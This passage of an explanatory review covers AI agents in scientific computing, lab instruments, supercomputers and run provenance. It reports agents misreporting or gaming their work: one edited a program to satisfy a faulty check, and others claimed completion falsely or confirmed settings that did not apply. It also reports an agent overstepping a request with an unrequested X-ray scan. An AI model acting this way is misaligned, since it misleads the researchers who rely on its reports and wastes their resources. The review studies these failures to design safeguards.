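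OpenAI has a commercial interest in the answer, and its employees led the report and worked on three of the eight projects. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), adds that five projects used only Codex, the company's coding agent, and the other three used both Codex and Claude Code. The contributors described their own work after finishing it, and Li and colleagues didn't independently reproduce every result. The report is therefore more useful for its examples of testing than as evidence of how often such projects succeed.

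Testing was easiest when an older program could provide the expected output. Agents changed nearly 10,000 lines of code for MHCflurry, which predicts the protein fragments that cells are likely to present to the immune system, and the new predictions matched the old ones within small tolerances. With almost no human help after the first prompt, an agent made HI.SIM, which simulates DNA sequencing data, about 31% faster, and its output still matched the original byte for byte.

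A rewrite of STAR, a program that finds where pieces of RNA belong in a genome, was harder. It eventually agreed with the original on more than 99.8% of 10,000 pieces of yeast RNA, but getting beyond 90% required tracing individual pieces through both programs to find out why their results differed.

A new method may have no older program to compare its output with. When agents added new features to a rewrite of bayesm, a statistics package, the first versions gave plausible averages but contained errors. The contributors found the errors by running more statistical checks, including tests on simulated data with known answers, and by comparing one feature with an existing implementation.

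The tests can be wrong too. In HelixForge, which inserts known mutations into sequencing data, a faulty check reported a problem that didn't exist, and the agent changed the main program to fix it. Li and colleagues also found that an agent's claim to have finished was unreliable. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) ignore the agent's final message and count a replication as complete only if the files it produced pass validation checks.

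Saving a program also preserves the choices the model made while writing it. Bai and colleagues gave two coding agents the same instructions for building a workflow that collects measurements of porous crystals from papers and compares them with calculations. The instructions recommended the least aggressive way of removing solvent molecules from a crystal structure. One agent's workflow usually removed only the loose solvent, while the other's used a structure with all the solvent removed whenever one was available. For one crystal, the two workflows calculated surface areas of 1,368 and 1,397 square metres per gram.

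The agents also wrote different checks. One workflow tested whether each structure file described the material in the paper, and it caught a mix-up that the other missed. Saving either workflow would make it repeatable, whether or not it included that check, so a laboratory has to review these choices first. The student could do this by comparing the program line by line with her answers to the thirty questions.

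### When fixed code repeats a mistake

A fixed tool repeats its mistakes exactly, so rerunning it won't reveal them. If a model writes new code for each run, the answers might differ, which would alert the researcher to a problem. A shared tool can also give everyone in a laboratory the same error, so comparing results with colleagues won't expose it.

A correct tool can start giving wrong results without anyone editing it. Zhou and colleagues warn that their tools may keep running and silently return incorrect results if a new version of E3SM changes its variable names or output format. They recommend tying each version of the tools to a particular E3SM release and regularly rerunning them on data with known results. The student could run this test on one reference dataset whenever somebody updates her instrument's software. The number her tool returns also needs checking, because a tool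 can pass the test and still fail on an unusual sample.

An error in fixed code is easier to correct once somebody finds it, because one correction fixes the method for everyone. If a model wrote a separate script for each sample, someone would have to inspect every script to find the ones with the mistake.

### Choosing an approach for the task

Early exploration benefits least from fixed code. A researcher who doesn't yet know which curve suits the data can let a model try several and compare them. Adamidis and colleagues agree that typed tools offer less when the researcher has no settled procedure or needs only an approximate answer. But exploring a new question doesn't always require a new method. Bai and colleagues asked their system why a sulphur compound gains and loses electrons at different voltages. The agent chose which molecules to study and how to interpret the results, while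 the fixed graph ran the same stability check on each molecule.

Fixed code is usually worth the effort for routine measurements. If every sample needs the same steps and settings, a saved program is the simplest choice, and a language model may not be needed. A typed tool makes more sense when people want to ask for the analysis in their own words or discuss the results. Turning an existing script into an ESFlow tool takes about 10 to 15 lines of description, which is little work for a laboratory that already trusts its scripts. If the questions vary but the methods don't, as in the 1000 Genomes example, it is better to let the model fill in a structured intent or combine tested tools.

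New methods need the most testing before anyone saves them as fixed code. A model can write the first version quickly, but its results may not match an older program's, and perhaps shouldn't, because the new method is supposed to do something different. The student could test a new method by generating artificial spectra with a known exponent, say 1.30, and adding realistic noise. If the program consistently returned 1.10, she would know it needed more work before she saved it as a tool.

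## Agents on live instruments and shared computing facilities

If a model fits the wrong curve to a saved spectrum, the student can redo the fit. An agent that controls her laser could do more lasting harm. If it set the power ten times too high, the light might damage the film before she noticed, and every later measurement would be of a damaged film.

A typed tool's result depends only on the data and the arguments, so $R = T(D, x)$. A live measurement also depends on the state of the instrument and the sample, $h_t$, and each action $x_t$ can change that state:

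$$(R_t, h_{t+1}) = E(h_t, x_t)$$

Sending the same commands tomorrow may therefore give a different result, even without a language model. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues note in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) that a measurement can alter a sample irreversibly, so researchers can't always return to an earlier state and try something else. The student can at least check for such changes by starting at the lowest laser power and repeating that measurement at the end. A difference in brightness means the film or the instrument has changed.

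### An accelerator with more than 230,000 channels

The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley is a synchrotron, a ring in which circulating electrons give off X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations, called beamlines. Its control system has more than 230,000 channels, through which software reads measurements and changes settings. Losing the beam usually interrupts dozens of experiments for at least half an hour. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system that operators there can open from every control room station.

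In their example, a user wanted to know whether certain adjustable magnets affect the size of the electron beam differently when they open than when they close. The user asked the agent to find the range over which each magnet had moved in the past three days, then sweep the magnet through that range and back while measuring the beam. The user specified 30 positions, a five-second wait at each one and five measurements.

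The model used a database of about 10,000 important channels to work out which ones the request referred to. It then wrote a plan and the Python code for each stage. Ordinary software ran the code in an isolated environment, with read-only access unless the task had to change something. The control system applied the same safety limits as it does to human operators, and an operator had to approve anything that would write to it. The framework behind the system can also limit the range of each channel and list the channels that an agent may or may not change.

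The magnets behaved as expected, with no significant difference between the two directions. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, but the measurement still took about an hour. If writing the script by hand takes three hours, the whole job would shrink from about four hours to a little over one.

This is a useful saving, but Hellert and colleagues give only this one worked example. They don't report how often the system wrote a faulty plan or how often operators rejected one. The user's request also specified most of the method, so the example gives little evidence of how the model would handle a vaguer request. The model writes new code for each task, so an operator has to judge an unfamiliar script every time.

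### Choosing where to point an X-ray beam

*Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (Vriza, Prince and colleagues, 2025) describes failures in more detail. The team tested agents on two instruments at Argonne National Laboratory: an X-ray nanoprobe that images materials at very small scales and a robot that makes polymer films. The model wrote Python code using each instrument's existing functions, and a second agent could review it. On the robot, the system asked a person for approval before running the code.

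In the hardest nanoprobe task, the agent had to compare two images of the same area, find a particle that was bright in one and isolated in the other, and move the beam there. Each model made four attempts at temperature zero, three with the same prompt and one with a reworded prompt. The supplement by Vriza and colleagues lists the score for every attempt:

| Model | Scores (%) | What the code did |
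|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Wrong location and an invented command |
| GPT-4o | 50, 50, 50, 50 | Right command, wrong location |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50, 0, 0, 50 | Right location with the wrong command, or both wrong |
| o3 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | Right location and right command |

The scores include partial credit, so 50% doesn't mean that half the attempts succeeded. GPT-4o chose the wrong place every time. Claude twice found the right coordinates but put them into a command that moves the beam *by* a distance instead of *to* a position, which would work only if the beam started at zero. By the standard that matters to the experiment, o3 succeeded four times and the other models never did.

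The scores range from 0% to 100% mostly because the models differ. Three of the four got the same score on every attempt, although GPT-4o picked a different wrong location when the prompt was reworded. Adamidis and colleagues take the range as proof that the process is volatile, but a laboratory can deal with differences between models by testing them before it chooses one.

A facility would have to test models on its own instrument. On the easiest robot task, moving a vial to a clamp, o3 scored 0% because it called functions that don't exist, while GPT-4o scored 100%. These models are old by late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to how often current models succeed.

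When asked only to move the beam to a single particle, Claude also ran an unrequested scan in all four attempts. An extra scan uses up beam time and exposes the sample to more X-rays, whereas an extra step in an analysis of saved data wastes a little time.

Running steps in the wrong order can also cause damage. GPT-4o mini wrote code that opened the robot's gripper before the clamp had closed on the vial. In three of its four attempts at a 25-step film-making task, o3 listed every step but would have failed at step 16 because its code uncapped a vial that nothing was holding.

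A schema gate that only checks each call by itself wouldn't catch these errors, because opening the gripper is a valid command. The software also has to track the instrument's state and allow an action only if it belongs to the set $A(h_t)$ of actions that are safe in that state. Here the rule could be that the gripper may not release a vial until a sensor detects that the clamp has closed. Engineers call such a rule an interlock, and it works the same way whether a model or a person sends the command.

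Human corrections helped a lot on the robot. Once the software had stored them, GPT-4o, Claude and o3 got all 25 steps right in every attempt. But these were the tasks people had taught them, and Vriza and colleagues expect that people will have to teach the agents new instruments and procedures first. Corrections also did little to improve the models' ability to read images. The instruments drift and need regular calibration, so a position that was correct when somebody taught it can become wrong without any change to the code.

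### Fifty hours at a beamline

The newest of these deployments ran for much longer. Luthra and colleagues report that a team of agents built on Claude Code, directed by one scientist, mapped two films of nanoparticles in three sessions totaling more than 50 active hours. Its predecessor at Brookhaven National Laboratory, described in *VISION* (2024), showed the model's output to the user and waited for confirmation before sending commands to the beamline.

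The scientist set the goals, such as finding the edge of a region with a particular structure. The agents interpreted these goals, wrote code and set up the experiment. Established software packages moved the instrument, analysed the X-ray patterns and calculated where to measure next. A separate program connected the agents to the beamline, and stopping that program at any time would disconnect them.

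Setting up a basic autonomous experiment at this beamline used to take about six hours. It took around two with the agents, and the team estimates it would now take one. The scientist also requested 23 changes to the set-up during the sessions, such as a new search region or goal. The median time from a request to the first measurement under the changed set-up was 22 minutes.

Checking the settings isn't enough to catch every error. In one case, the scientist wanted the agents to be able to place measurements as close as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent confirmed this setting, but the points on the map still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The scientist noticed, and another agent found and fixed the fault in the code. A program that compared requested and measured positions could have caught the problem.

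The scientist could tell something was wrong because they knew what the map should look like. *EAA* (2026), which describes agents that operate motors, shutters and detectors, suggests that a chat interface could help inexperienced users run experiments with more confidence. But those users would also be the least likely to notice a fault like this one.

Luthra and colleagues traced who introduced and who caught each error that came to light. Depending on the session, the lead agent introduced 45–61% of these errors and caught 41–48%, including many of its own. Errors introduced by others and caught by the scientist made up 8–18% of the total. The scientist also made mistakes, including one value that was wrong by a factor of ten, which the agents corrected. In the session where the scientist caught the fewest errors, the software compacted the lead agent's context 21 times, and the other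 agents corrected many of the lead agent's statements about their work.

This is much better evidence than a single successful run, but it isn't a failure rate. The percentages are shares of the errors that somebody found, so they don't show how many errors occurred per hour or how many everyone missed. The study also involved only one scientist, one beamline and one agent platform.

### Acting under a researcher's name

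A faulty supercomputer job doesn't damage a sample, but it uses up part of a research group's limited computer time, which the group can't get back. If the job uses 1,000 node-hours (a node-hour is one machine running for one hour) and the agent retries it three times, the mistake can waste up to 4,000 node-hours.

*Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (Pan, Chard and colleagues, 2025) describes MCP servers that let agents use Globus, a service that moves research data and runs functions on remote computers, and check the status of supercomputers at Argonne and the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center. It reports four case studies with Claude Sonnet 4.

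In one of these, the agent compared motor proteins from several species of bacteria. The prompt specified the computers, folders and installed software. The agent checked that both supercomputers were available, downloaded and aligned the protein sequences on one, copied them to the other, and built evolutionary trees at both sites. It wrote the Python functions it needed itself.

In the system's formal description, the model makes a plan, finds a suitable tool and computer for each task, and executes the steps. Before each step, the service checks that the user has permission. A workflow counts as successful if the agent finds a tool and computer for every task and each step runs with permission and without an error. A workflow that analyzed the wrong protein would also count as successful if it met these conditions.

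In a small case study on copper structures, the main text gives an energy of −130.71 electronvolts for the first structure and describes a batch of 49 others. The agent's output in the appendix gives −131.229 electronvolts and a batch of 50. The two sets of figures may come from different runs, which leaves some doubt about which run produced which result.

The agents often recovered from errors, for instance by correcting a file path after a transfer failed. They also repeated mistakes within a session, left some tasks unfinished and drew different charts for similar requests. Pan, Chard and colleagues don't report how often any of this happened.

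Their agents act with the user's own credentials. The MCP servers run in an environment the user controls, and the software requests further permissions when a task needs them. This is convenient, but the facility can check only whether the researcher is allowed to run a job, not whether she intended to. If she can delete her group's files, an agent with her permissions can delete them too. It would be safer to give the agent its own credentials, linked to her name but limited to one folder and a fixed number of node-hours. The node-hour limit would cap the computing time used by the retries in the example above, regardless of the model's output.

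The US Department of Energy, which funds these facilities, has begun to collect advice on such questions. *Best Practices for Scientific AI Workflows*, by Britton, Cappello and colleagues, includes a chapter on agents that act as users, among other methods for keeping AI within technical and institutional limits. It covers the evaluation of agents separately, as part of assessing whether AI brings an advantage to the whole workflow. This distinction is sensible because an agent with the right permissions can still waste computer time.

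The draft, whose first release is dated May 2026, is based on about 143 responses from across the department. Generative AI wrote the first version of large parts of it, and the team was still reviewing those parts for accuracy, so a laboratory should treat it as a list of problems to work through and not yet as an official standard.

### When each experiment depends on the last

In a closed-loop experiment, software uses the results so far to choose what to try next. A poor early choice can therefore affect everything that follows. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran the same search many times to measure how much the outcome varies.

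The goal was to find a mixture of ten ingredients that produces hydrogen from water as fast as possible under light. A computer model of the chemistry stood in for the laboratory, which made repeated runs affordable. Each run had a budget of 150 experiments in batches of ten. The language models worked together with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that estimates which untested mixtures are worth trying. The best possible rate was 28.37 micromoles per hour:

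| Method | Average best rate after 150 experiments | Standard deviation | Runs that found the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 11.6 | 4.4 | 0 of 20 |
| With o4-mini | 20.2 | 4.4 | 1 of 20 |
| With Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7 | 4.9 | 2 of 20 |
| With GPT-5 mini | 21.5 | 2.8 | 0 of 20 |
| With GPT-5 | 25.1 | 4.2 | 9 of 20 |
| With o3 | 25.3 | 2.9 | 4 of 20 |

All five models helped considerably, but individual runs could still go badly. One Gemini run ended at 9.25, less than half of that model's average and worse than the average without any language model. The strategy in the log was reasonable, but the model had failed to write its first set of experiments in the correct format. A schema check could have detected this before the search continued. Some of the variation comes from Bayesian optimisation, which also involves random choices and varied about as much without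 the language models.

A real laboratory would usually run the search once, without 19 other runs for comparison. For a single attempt, o3 looks like the better choice because its average is slightly higher and its results vary less. With three attempts, GPT-5 would have about an 83% chance of finding the optimum at least once ($1 - 0.55^3$), compared with 49% for o3. These are rough estimates from 20 runs of each model. Three attempts would take 450 experiments.

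Several of the same researchers have since moved to a real robotic laboratory. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues describe the practical work of keeping conditions steady. They replaced the stock solutions at least every four days and bubbled nitrogen through them to limit dissolved oxygen. They needed two batches of some catalysts, and compared the batches' optical properties and particle sizes.

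They also repeated the language model's part of the process 20 times at batch 1 and 20 times at batch 24 to see how much its choices varied. This is a good way to study an agent on a live instrument, because querying the model again from a saved point takes little compute and uses no chemicals, and the laboratory only has to carry out one of the proposals. Their software can also roll back a campaign's record, but it can't recover the chemicals already used.

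### How close this is to routine use

Adamidis and colleagues describe deployed laboratory agents as rare. Their own platform, FORTHought, is in daily use, but it analyses measurements after researchers have taken them. The systems that control instruments or submit jobs are mostly at an earlier stage:

| Work | Stage | Evidence about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hellert and colleagues | Installed in a working control room | One successful experiment |
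| Luthra and colleagues | Pilot over three sessions | Shares of the errors that people or agents caught |
| Vriza and colleagues | Demonstration on two instruments | Scores from four attempts per task |
| Pan, Chard and colleagues | Demonstration with four case studies | Examples of errors, without a rate |
| Cissé and colleagues | Simulation | Results of 20 runs per model |

The Molecular Foundry (2026), a research centre at Berkeley Lab, reports that an agent has operated an electron microscope through long series of tilting, focusing and imaging "with minimal human supervision or errors". Its summary doesn't quantify the supervision or the errors.

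A few successes leave a lot of room for failure. If a system has succeeded in $n$ independent runs and never failed, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After one success, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 95%. After the four successful nanoprobe attempts by o3, it is 53%, and those attempts weren't really independent because three used the same prompt at temperature zero. To rule out a failure rate above 5% at the same confidence level, a laboratory would need 59 successes in a row, and few facilities would give up that much beam time for a test.

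Some testing can be done in simulators. The schema-checking instrument server described earlier has 30 typed tools, and its developers have so far tested it only in software. All 120 tests that need no hardware pass every time. Of another 15 tests that include a local language model, 12 to 15 pass, depending on the run. Before a model controls expensive equipment, tests like these can reveal that it sends commands in the wrong order. They can't reveal a worn motor or an ageing sample unless somebody has built those faults into the simulator.

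A run can go smoothly and still lead to a wrong scientific claim. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that instrument success and scientific validity need different evaluators. Its example is A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory for making new materials. In January 2026, A-Lab's researchers published a correction revising their claims about which materials were new and how well the syntheses had worked.

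## Recording a run so that it can be audited and replayed

Suppose the student's agent reports an exponent of 1.30. The chat might contain her request, two failed fits, several versions of the code and a plot. A colleague who reads it a year later may not be able to tell which fit produced the 1.30, which copy of the data it used, or how wide the window was if the tool filled in a default. The chat can also differ from what the model received, because the system may add hidden instructions or compact earlier messages.

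*From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) points out that a transcript mixes drafts, tool output and final answers without marking which result later steps should use. A person can often work this out, but software can't reliably. Some agent frameworks log every prompt and reply, but *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) notes that these logs are typically separate from the record of the rest of the workflow, which makes it hard to trace what a reply affected.

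### A record of one small run

PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes where data came from in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing such as a file or a number. An activity, such as a peak fit, uses entities and produces new ones. An agent in PROV is any person, organisation or piece of software responsible for an activity, so a student can be an agent as well as a language model.

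Part of the record for her run could look like this:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `used(peak_fit, spectra)` | The peak fit read the 21 spectrum files |
| `wasGeneratedBy(heights, peak_fit)` | The peak fit produced the table of heights |
| `used(power_law_fit, heights)` | The power-law fit read that table |
| `wasGeneratedBy(exponent, power_law_fit)` | The power-law fit produced the exponent |
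| `wasInformedBy(peak_fit, model_call)` | A call to the language model supplied the settings for the peak fit |
| `wasAssociatedWith(peak_fit, assistant)` | The student's AI assistant was responsible for the peak fit |

A colleague can follow these statements back from the exponent to the spectra and to the model call that set the window. If a spectrum turns out to be faulty, she can follow them forward to every result that depends on it.

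The statements only connect the parts of the run. Each part also needs enough detail for someone to check it or run it again:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider, settings and date | The same name may later point to a different model |
| The full prompt and context of each model call | An instruction in the chat may have been missing from the context |
| Tool versions and descriptions | New code can change a result, and a new description can change which tool the model picks |
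| Resolved arguments, including defaults | `fit_peak(curve="Voigt")` doesn't show that the window was 40 nm |
| Hashes of input and output files | Someone may have edited a file without renaming it |
| Random seeds and the software environment | Some tools use random numbers, and library updates can change results |
| Approvals | The call that ran should match the one a person approved |
| Failed and discarded attempts | Readers can see whether 1.30 was the first result or the fortieth |

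*Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow*, a technical report on using language models in clinical research, has a checklist with many of the same items. It also recommends keeping a log of known errors and having two people check critical results.

The software that runs the tools should write the record, because a record generated by the model may not match what ran.

### What PROV-AGENT and Workflow Run RO-Crate capture

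Souza and colleagues extended PROV to cover agents built on language models. Their format, PROV-AGENT, records each model call with its prompt, reply, model name, provider and settings such as temperature. It links the call to the tool that used the reply, and the tool to its input and output data. It can also record which machine ran each step and how much the step used the processor. The open-source program Flowcept captures this information automatically once developers add one line above a tool's code and wrap the model.

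One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a physics simulation predicts the effects of several control options, and another program scores them. GPT-4o then chooses an option, taking its earlier choices into account, so one bad choice can affect many later layers. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, a researcher can trace it back to the prompt, scores and sensor data, and forward to the layers that followed.

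The evaluation used a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation wasn't ready. The evaluation demonstrated five kinds of search but didn't measure how often the record misses something. The format can store model and tool versions, but the first implementation stored only an ID and a name for each agent. A laboratory that adopts the format should check that its implementation records tool versions.

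Workflow Run RO-Crate is better suited to archiving and sharing a run. An RO-Crate is a folder of research files with a metadata file that both people and software can read. Leo, Crusoe and colleagues (2023), in *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate*, define three levels of detail:

| Profile | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Process Run Crate | One or more programs that contribute to a result, even without a formal workflow |
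| Workflow Run Crate | A predefined workflow, run as a whole |
| Provenance Run Crate | A predefined workflow and each step of its run |

In one of their examples, a man uses one command to extract the first ten lines of a file and another to sort them. He never writes a workflow, but the record contains one implicitly because the first command's output is the second's input. An agent that chooses its tool calls one at a time produces the same kind of record, and the Process Run Crate would suit that record well.

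Leo and colleagues also distinguish the plan from what happened. The student might plan to fit every spectrum with the tool, while the record of the run shows that the fit failed on spectrum 14. Six workflow systems can produce these crates, so a laboratory can compare runs from different systems. The profiles describe software, data and people but not prompts or model calls, which a laboratory would have to add itself.

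### Three ways to repeat the run

A colleague who has this record can retrieve the stored results, run the same tool calls again, or ask the model again. A match means something different in each case:

| What the colleague does | If the results match | If they don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves the stored outputs and checks their hashes | The files are intact and the record leads to the right ones | Someone changed or replaced a file, or the record is wrong |
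| Reruns the saved tool calls on the saved data | The recorded steps are enough to produce the result | The data, code, settings, seed or environment differ, or rounding does |
| Gives the model the same prompt and context | The model can reach the same result again | The model made another choice, or the company changed the model |

The first check is quick, but it would pass even if the 1.30 came from a typing error in a file. Rerunning the calls would catch that error, but not a mistake in the tool.

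If a rerun gives 1.27 instead of 1.30, the record can help the colleague find the cause. She compares each step's inputs and outputs with the stored ones, allowing for harmless rounding. If the spectra match but the peak heights don't, the difference arose in the peak fit, and she can look there for a changed library or default. Without the intermediate table, she would have to search the whole analysis.

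If asking the model again produces an analysis that differs from the recorded one, either the request and context allow more than one analysis or the model has changed. The record may still be sound. When the tool calls control an instrument, rerunning them produces a new measurement, so only the analysis of the saved measurements can be replayed.

### Retrieving results and branching from them

*R-LAM*, from January 2026, uses "replay" for retrieving stored outputs, without running anything again. Its software requires the model to propose each action in a fixed form:

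$$a = \langle \text{id, type, inputs, parameters, preconditions, effects, metadata} \rangle$$

For a peak fit, the inputs would be the spectra, and the parameters would include the curve and window. The preconditions could require that the files exist, and the effects could include a new table of heights. The software checks the action, runs it and adds it to a graph of everything that has happened. A failed action stays in the graph, and any attempt to recover from it becomes a new action linked to the failure.

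A researcher can also start a new branch from any point. If the student moves the split between her two power laws from 10 to 12 microwatts, the software reuses the stored peak heights and reruns only the later steps. The original run is unchanged.

The evaluation compared R-LAM with an ordinary script and with a model that called tools without these restrictions. Each carried out the same five steps to train a classifier on a well-known breast cancer dataset, and all three reached an accuracy of 0.9877:

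| Method | Repeatable | Share of actions recorded | Failures visible | Results vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Yes | 0% | Yes | No |
| Model without restrictions | No | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Model with R-LAM | Yes | 100% | Yes | No |

These scores mostly follow from the design. The unrestricted model had no recording system, so it couldn't score above zero for recorded actions. The article credits the model with visible failures, even though it reports that the model kept no structured record of them. It also counts the script as repeatable, although the script must run again and the article defines repeatability as identical outputs without rerunning.

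The 100% figure also calls for caution, because *R-LAM* treats an action that isn't in the log as if it never happened. An agent that also had a terminal could change a file without leaving an entry in the log. A laboratory would need an independent count of actions, for example from the operating system, to find out what the log missed.

### Rerunning only what a change affects

Researchers often revise an analysis after the first result. If they ask a model to update everything, it may also change parts that were already correct. Rosen and Rosen propose execution lineage, which stores the work as a graph and gives every step an identity:

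$$k_v = h(\sigma_v, x_v, \{k_u : u \in \text{pred}(v)\})$$

Here $h$ is a hash function, $\sigma_v$ is the specification of step $v$, $x_v$ is a hash of its inputs, and the $k_u$ are the identities of the steps it directly depends on. If $k_v$ hasn't changed, the software reuses the stored result.

Suppose the student replaces spectrum 14 with a corrected file. This changes the identity of its peak fit and of the power-law fit, which depends on that peak fit. Those two steps run again, and the other 20 peak fits stay as they are. If she changes only the split between the power laws, none of the 21 peak fits runs again.

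Nextflow already does something similar for ordinary programs. Execution lineage extends the idea to steps that call a language model, where reuse matters more because a second call might give a different answer. The record should also include a hash of each output, since two calls with the same $k_v$ can still produce different text.

Rosen and Rosen tested this on memos about expanding telehealth, with GPT-5.2 at temperature 0.7 and three runs per method. In the first task, new information arrived about recruiting staff, which had no bearing on the memo. The right response was to leave the memo alone:

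| Method | Memo unchanged | Added irrelevant material | Input tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model updates the memo | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 11,655 | 33.5 s |
| Same, but told what changed | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 11,694 | 55.0 s |
| Execution lineage | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 382 | 7.9 s |

The second task added a budget limit to one of the memo's supporting documents. All three methods included the limit in the final memo every time. With execution lineage, the memo also agreed fully with the supporting documents, scoring 1.00 compared with 0.50 for the other two methods. Execution lineage took 73.6 seconds, about twice as long as the others, because it updated the affected documents one after another.

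The first result is close to guaranteed, because the software had a map showing that the memo didn't depend on recruiting, and the comparison methods had no such map. In the second task, the comparison methods seem to have produced only a new memo, which would explain why it no longer matched the older documents. Both researchers work for ThruWire, and the test covers one subject and one model family. Still, the test shows that telling a model what changed may not stop it from rewriting work that should stay the same.

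The map must also be correct. If $\sigma_v$ omits a tool's version, updating the tool doesn't change $k_v$, and the software reuses an outdated result.

### Can someone else follow the written method?

A record can contain everything a computer needs to repeat a run and still leave a reader unsure of the method. *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this problem, called AIRepr. One model analyses a dataset and produces both code and a written description of the steps. A second model receives only the description and minimal context, such as file names, and writes its own code. The analysis passes if both programs give the same result.

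They tested five models on 1,032 tasks, always with GPT-4o as the second model, and a human expert checked a sample of 350 judgments. These are the pass rates for two of the models on the hardest set, 239 tasks from real research:

| Instructions to the first model | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 42.7% | 55.2% |
| Also write steps that a person could replicate | 48.5% | 60.3% |
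| Think step by step, then revise after a failed check | 58.6% | 71.6% |

Two experienced human analysts spent about 240 hours on the same tasks, and 66.5% of their analyses passed. Some failures may reflect mistakes by the second model, but even people trying to document their work well often left something out.

Analyses that passed were more likely to be correct, and revising after a failed check raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average. Passing is still weak evidence, however. No model got more than 35.6% of these tasks right by the benchmark's answers, so at least 36% of o3-mini's analyses in the best case passed the check and were wrong. The two models can also make the same unstated assumption. If both drop rows by default when the organisation is blank, their results will match even though the description never mentions blanks.

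The models in this study are old, but a laboratory can easily repeat the test with current ones. The student could give her written method and the spectra to a different model, or to a new colleague, and see whether they get the same exponent. A different result would suggest that she forgot to write something down, such as the moving window.

### What ran and why

A record of what ran doesn't show why the model chose it. One of the searches that Souza and colleagues describe retrieves "the reasoning behind the decision" from the model's reply. That text is the model's explanation, which may not be the real cause of the choice. The model might write that a Lorentzian suits the shape of the peak when an example in the tool's description actually determined the choice. The record should therefore label such text as the model's stated reason.

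A researcher can use the saved context to test the reason. They restore the context from just before the choice, remove the example from the tool's description and ask the model 20 times, then ask it another 20 times with the example left in. If the model chooses the Lorentzian 18 times with the example and 3 times without it, the example influenced the choice. This test requires access to the same model, and it doesn't explain how the model reached one particular answer.

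People's decisions need a record too. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, 3 December 2026), Trattner observes that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. AI systems now even help decide what to study. Trattner proposes keeping a short record during the work so that others can check those choices.

The student might record that the model suggested using the area under the peak, that she chose the height instead to match her earlier samples, and that she hadn't yet seen an exponent. She could write this in a minute at the time, but might not remember the order of events a year later.

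Few published papers contain anything like this. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which of its suggestions the researchers accepted, revised or rejected. According to *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, even a statement that names the tool and its purpose doesn't reliably indicate that a paper shares its code or data. A decision record for every use would be excessive, though. *Disclosure is not documentation* treats a brief statement as often enough for spelling and grammar, and recommends a structured record only for uses that affect the scholarly work.

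### The draft rules for making medicines

Inspectors already expect medicine manufacturers to document their processes. The EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) are due to gain an annex on AI, *Annex 22*, which European regulators developed with PIC/S, an international group of inspectors. The consultation draft covers models in critical uses, where an error could directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that don't learn during use and that give identical outputs for identical inputs, and it states that language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". For less critical work, qualified staff must make sure that a language model's output is suitable.

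For the models it allows, the draft requires companies to keep the test plan, the test data and a record of any deviation from the plan. They must document every change to the model or the system around it and assess whether to retest. If a company relies on human review to compensate for less testing, it must also keep records of those reviews.

These rules were still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received about 1,300 comments, and minutes of a June meeting (EMA, 2026) give early 2027 as the expected publication date. The ban on language models may soften. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a workshop held in June and July, reports that responses to the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing them. On that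 page, EMA asks experts whether safeguards can ensure traceability and stay effective when the underlying model changes.

The draft's reliance on determinism is questionable. A language model on a company's own hardware can give identical outputs with the right software, yet the draft excludes language models by name. A system can also give the same wrong output every time. The Pharmaceutical Online column, by a compliance consultant, describes an AI tool that rated the risk of manufacturing problems. It always rated problems at one packaging site as medium or low, because it had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products. Each rating looked reasonable to the person who approved it. Reviewers noticed the error only when they compared several months of records.

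### Storage, privacy and closed models

The text of a run takes up little space if the software saves each message only once. If an agent took 695 turns, the average in *BixBench3*, and its context grew steadily to 100,000 tokens at about four bytes each, saving the whole context at every turn would take about 139 megabytes. Saving each message once, with a list of the messages in each context, would take less than a megabyte. Scientific data can be far larger, so a record may hold only a hash and a link. An auditor can use the hash to detect that a file has changed, but not to recover the original.

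Privacy is a harder problem, because a full log copies everything the agent reads, including any patient file it opens by mistake. The checklist in *Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow* requires researchers to confirm that prompts and contexts contain no identifiable data. Replacing sensitive values with ordinary hashes isn't enough, because anyone could hash all of the roughly 36,500 possible dates of birth in a century and look for a match. A laboratory could publish a redacted log and keep the full one under restricted access for auditors, but outside readers then couldn't repeat the model calls exactly.

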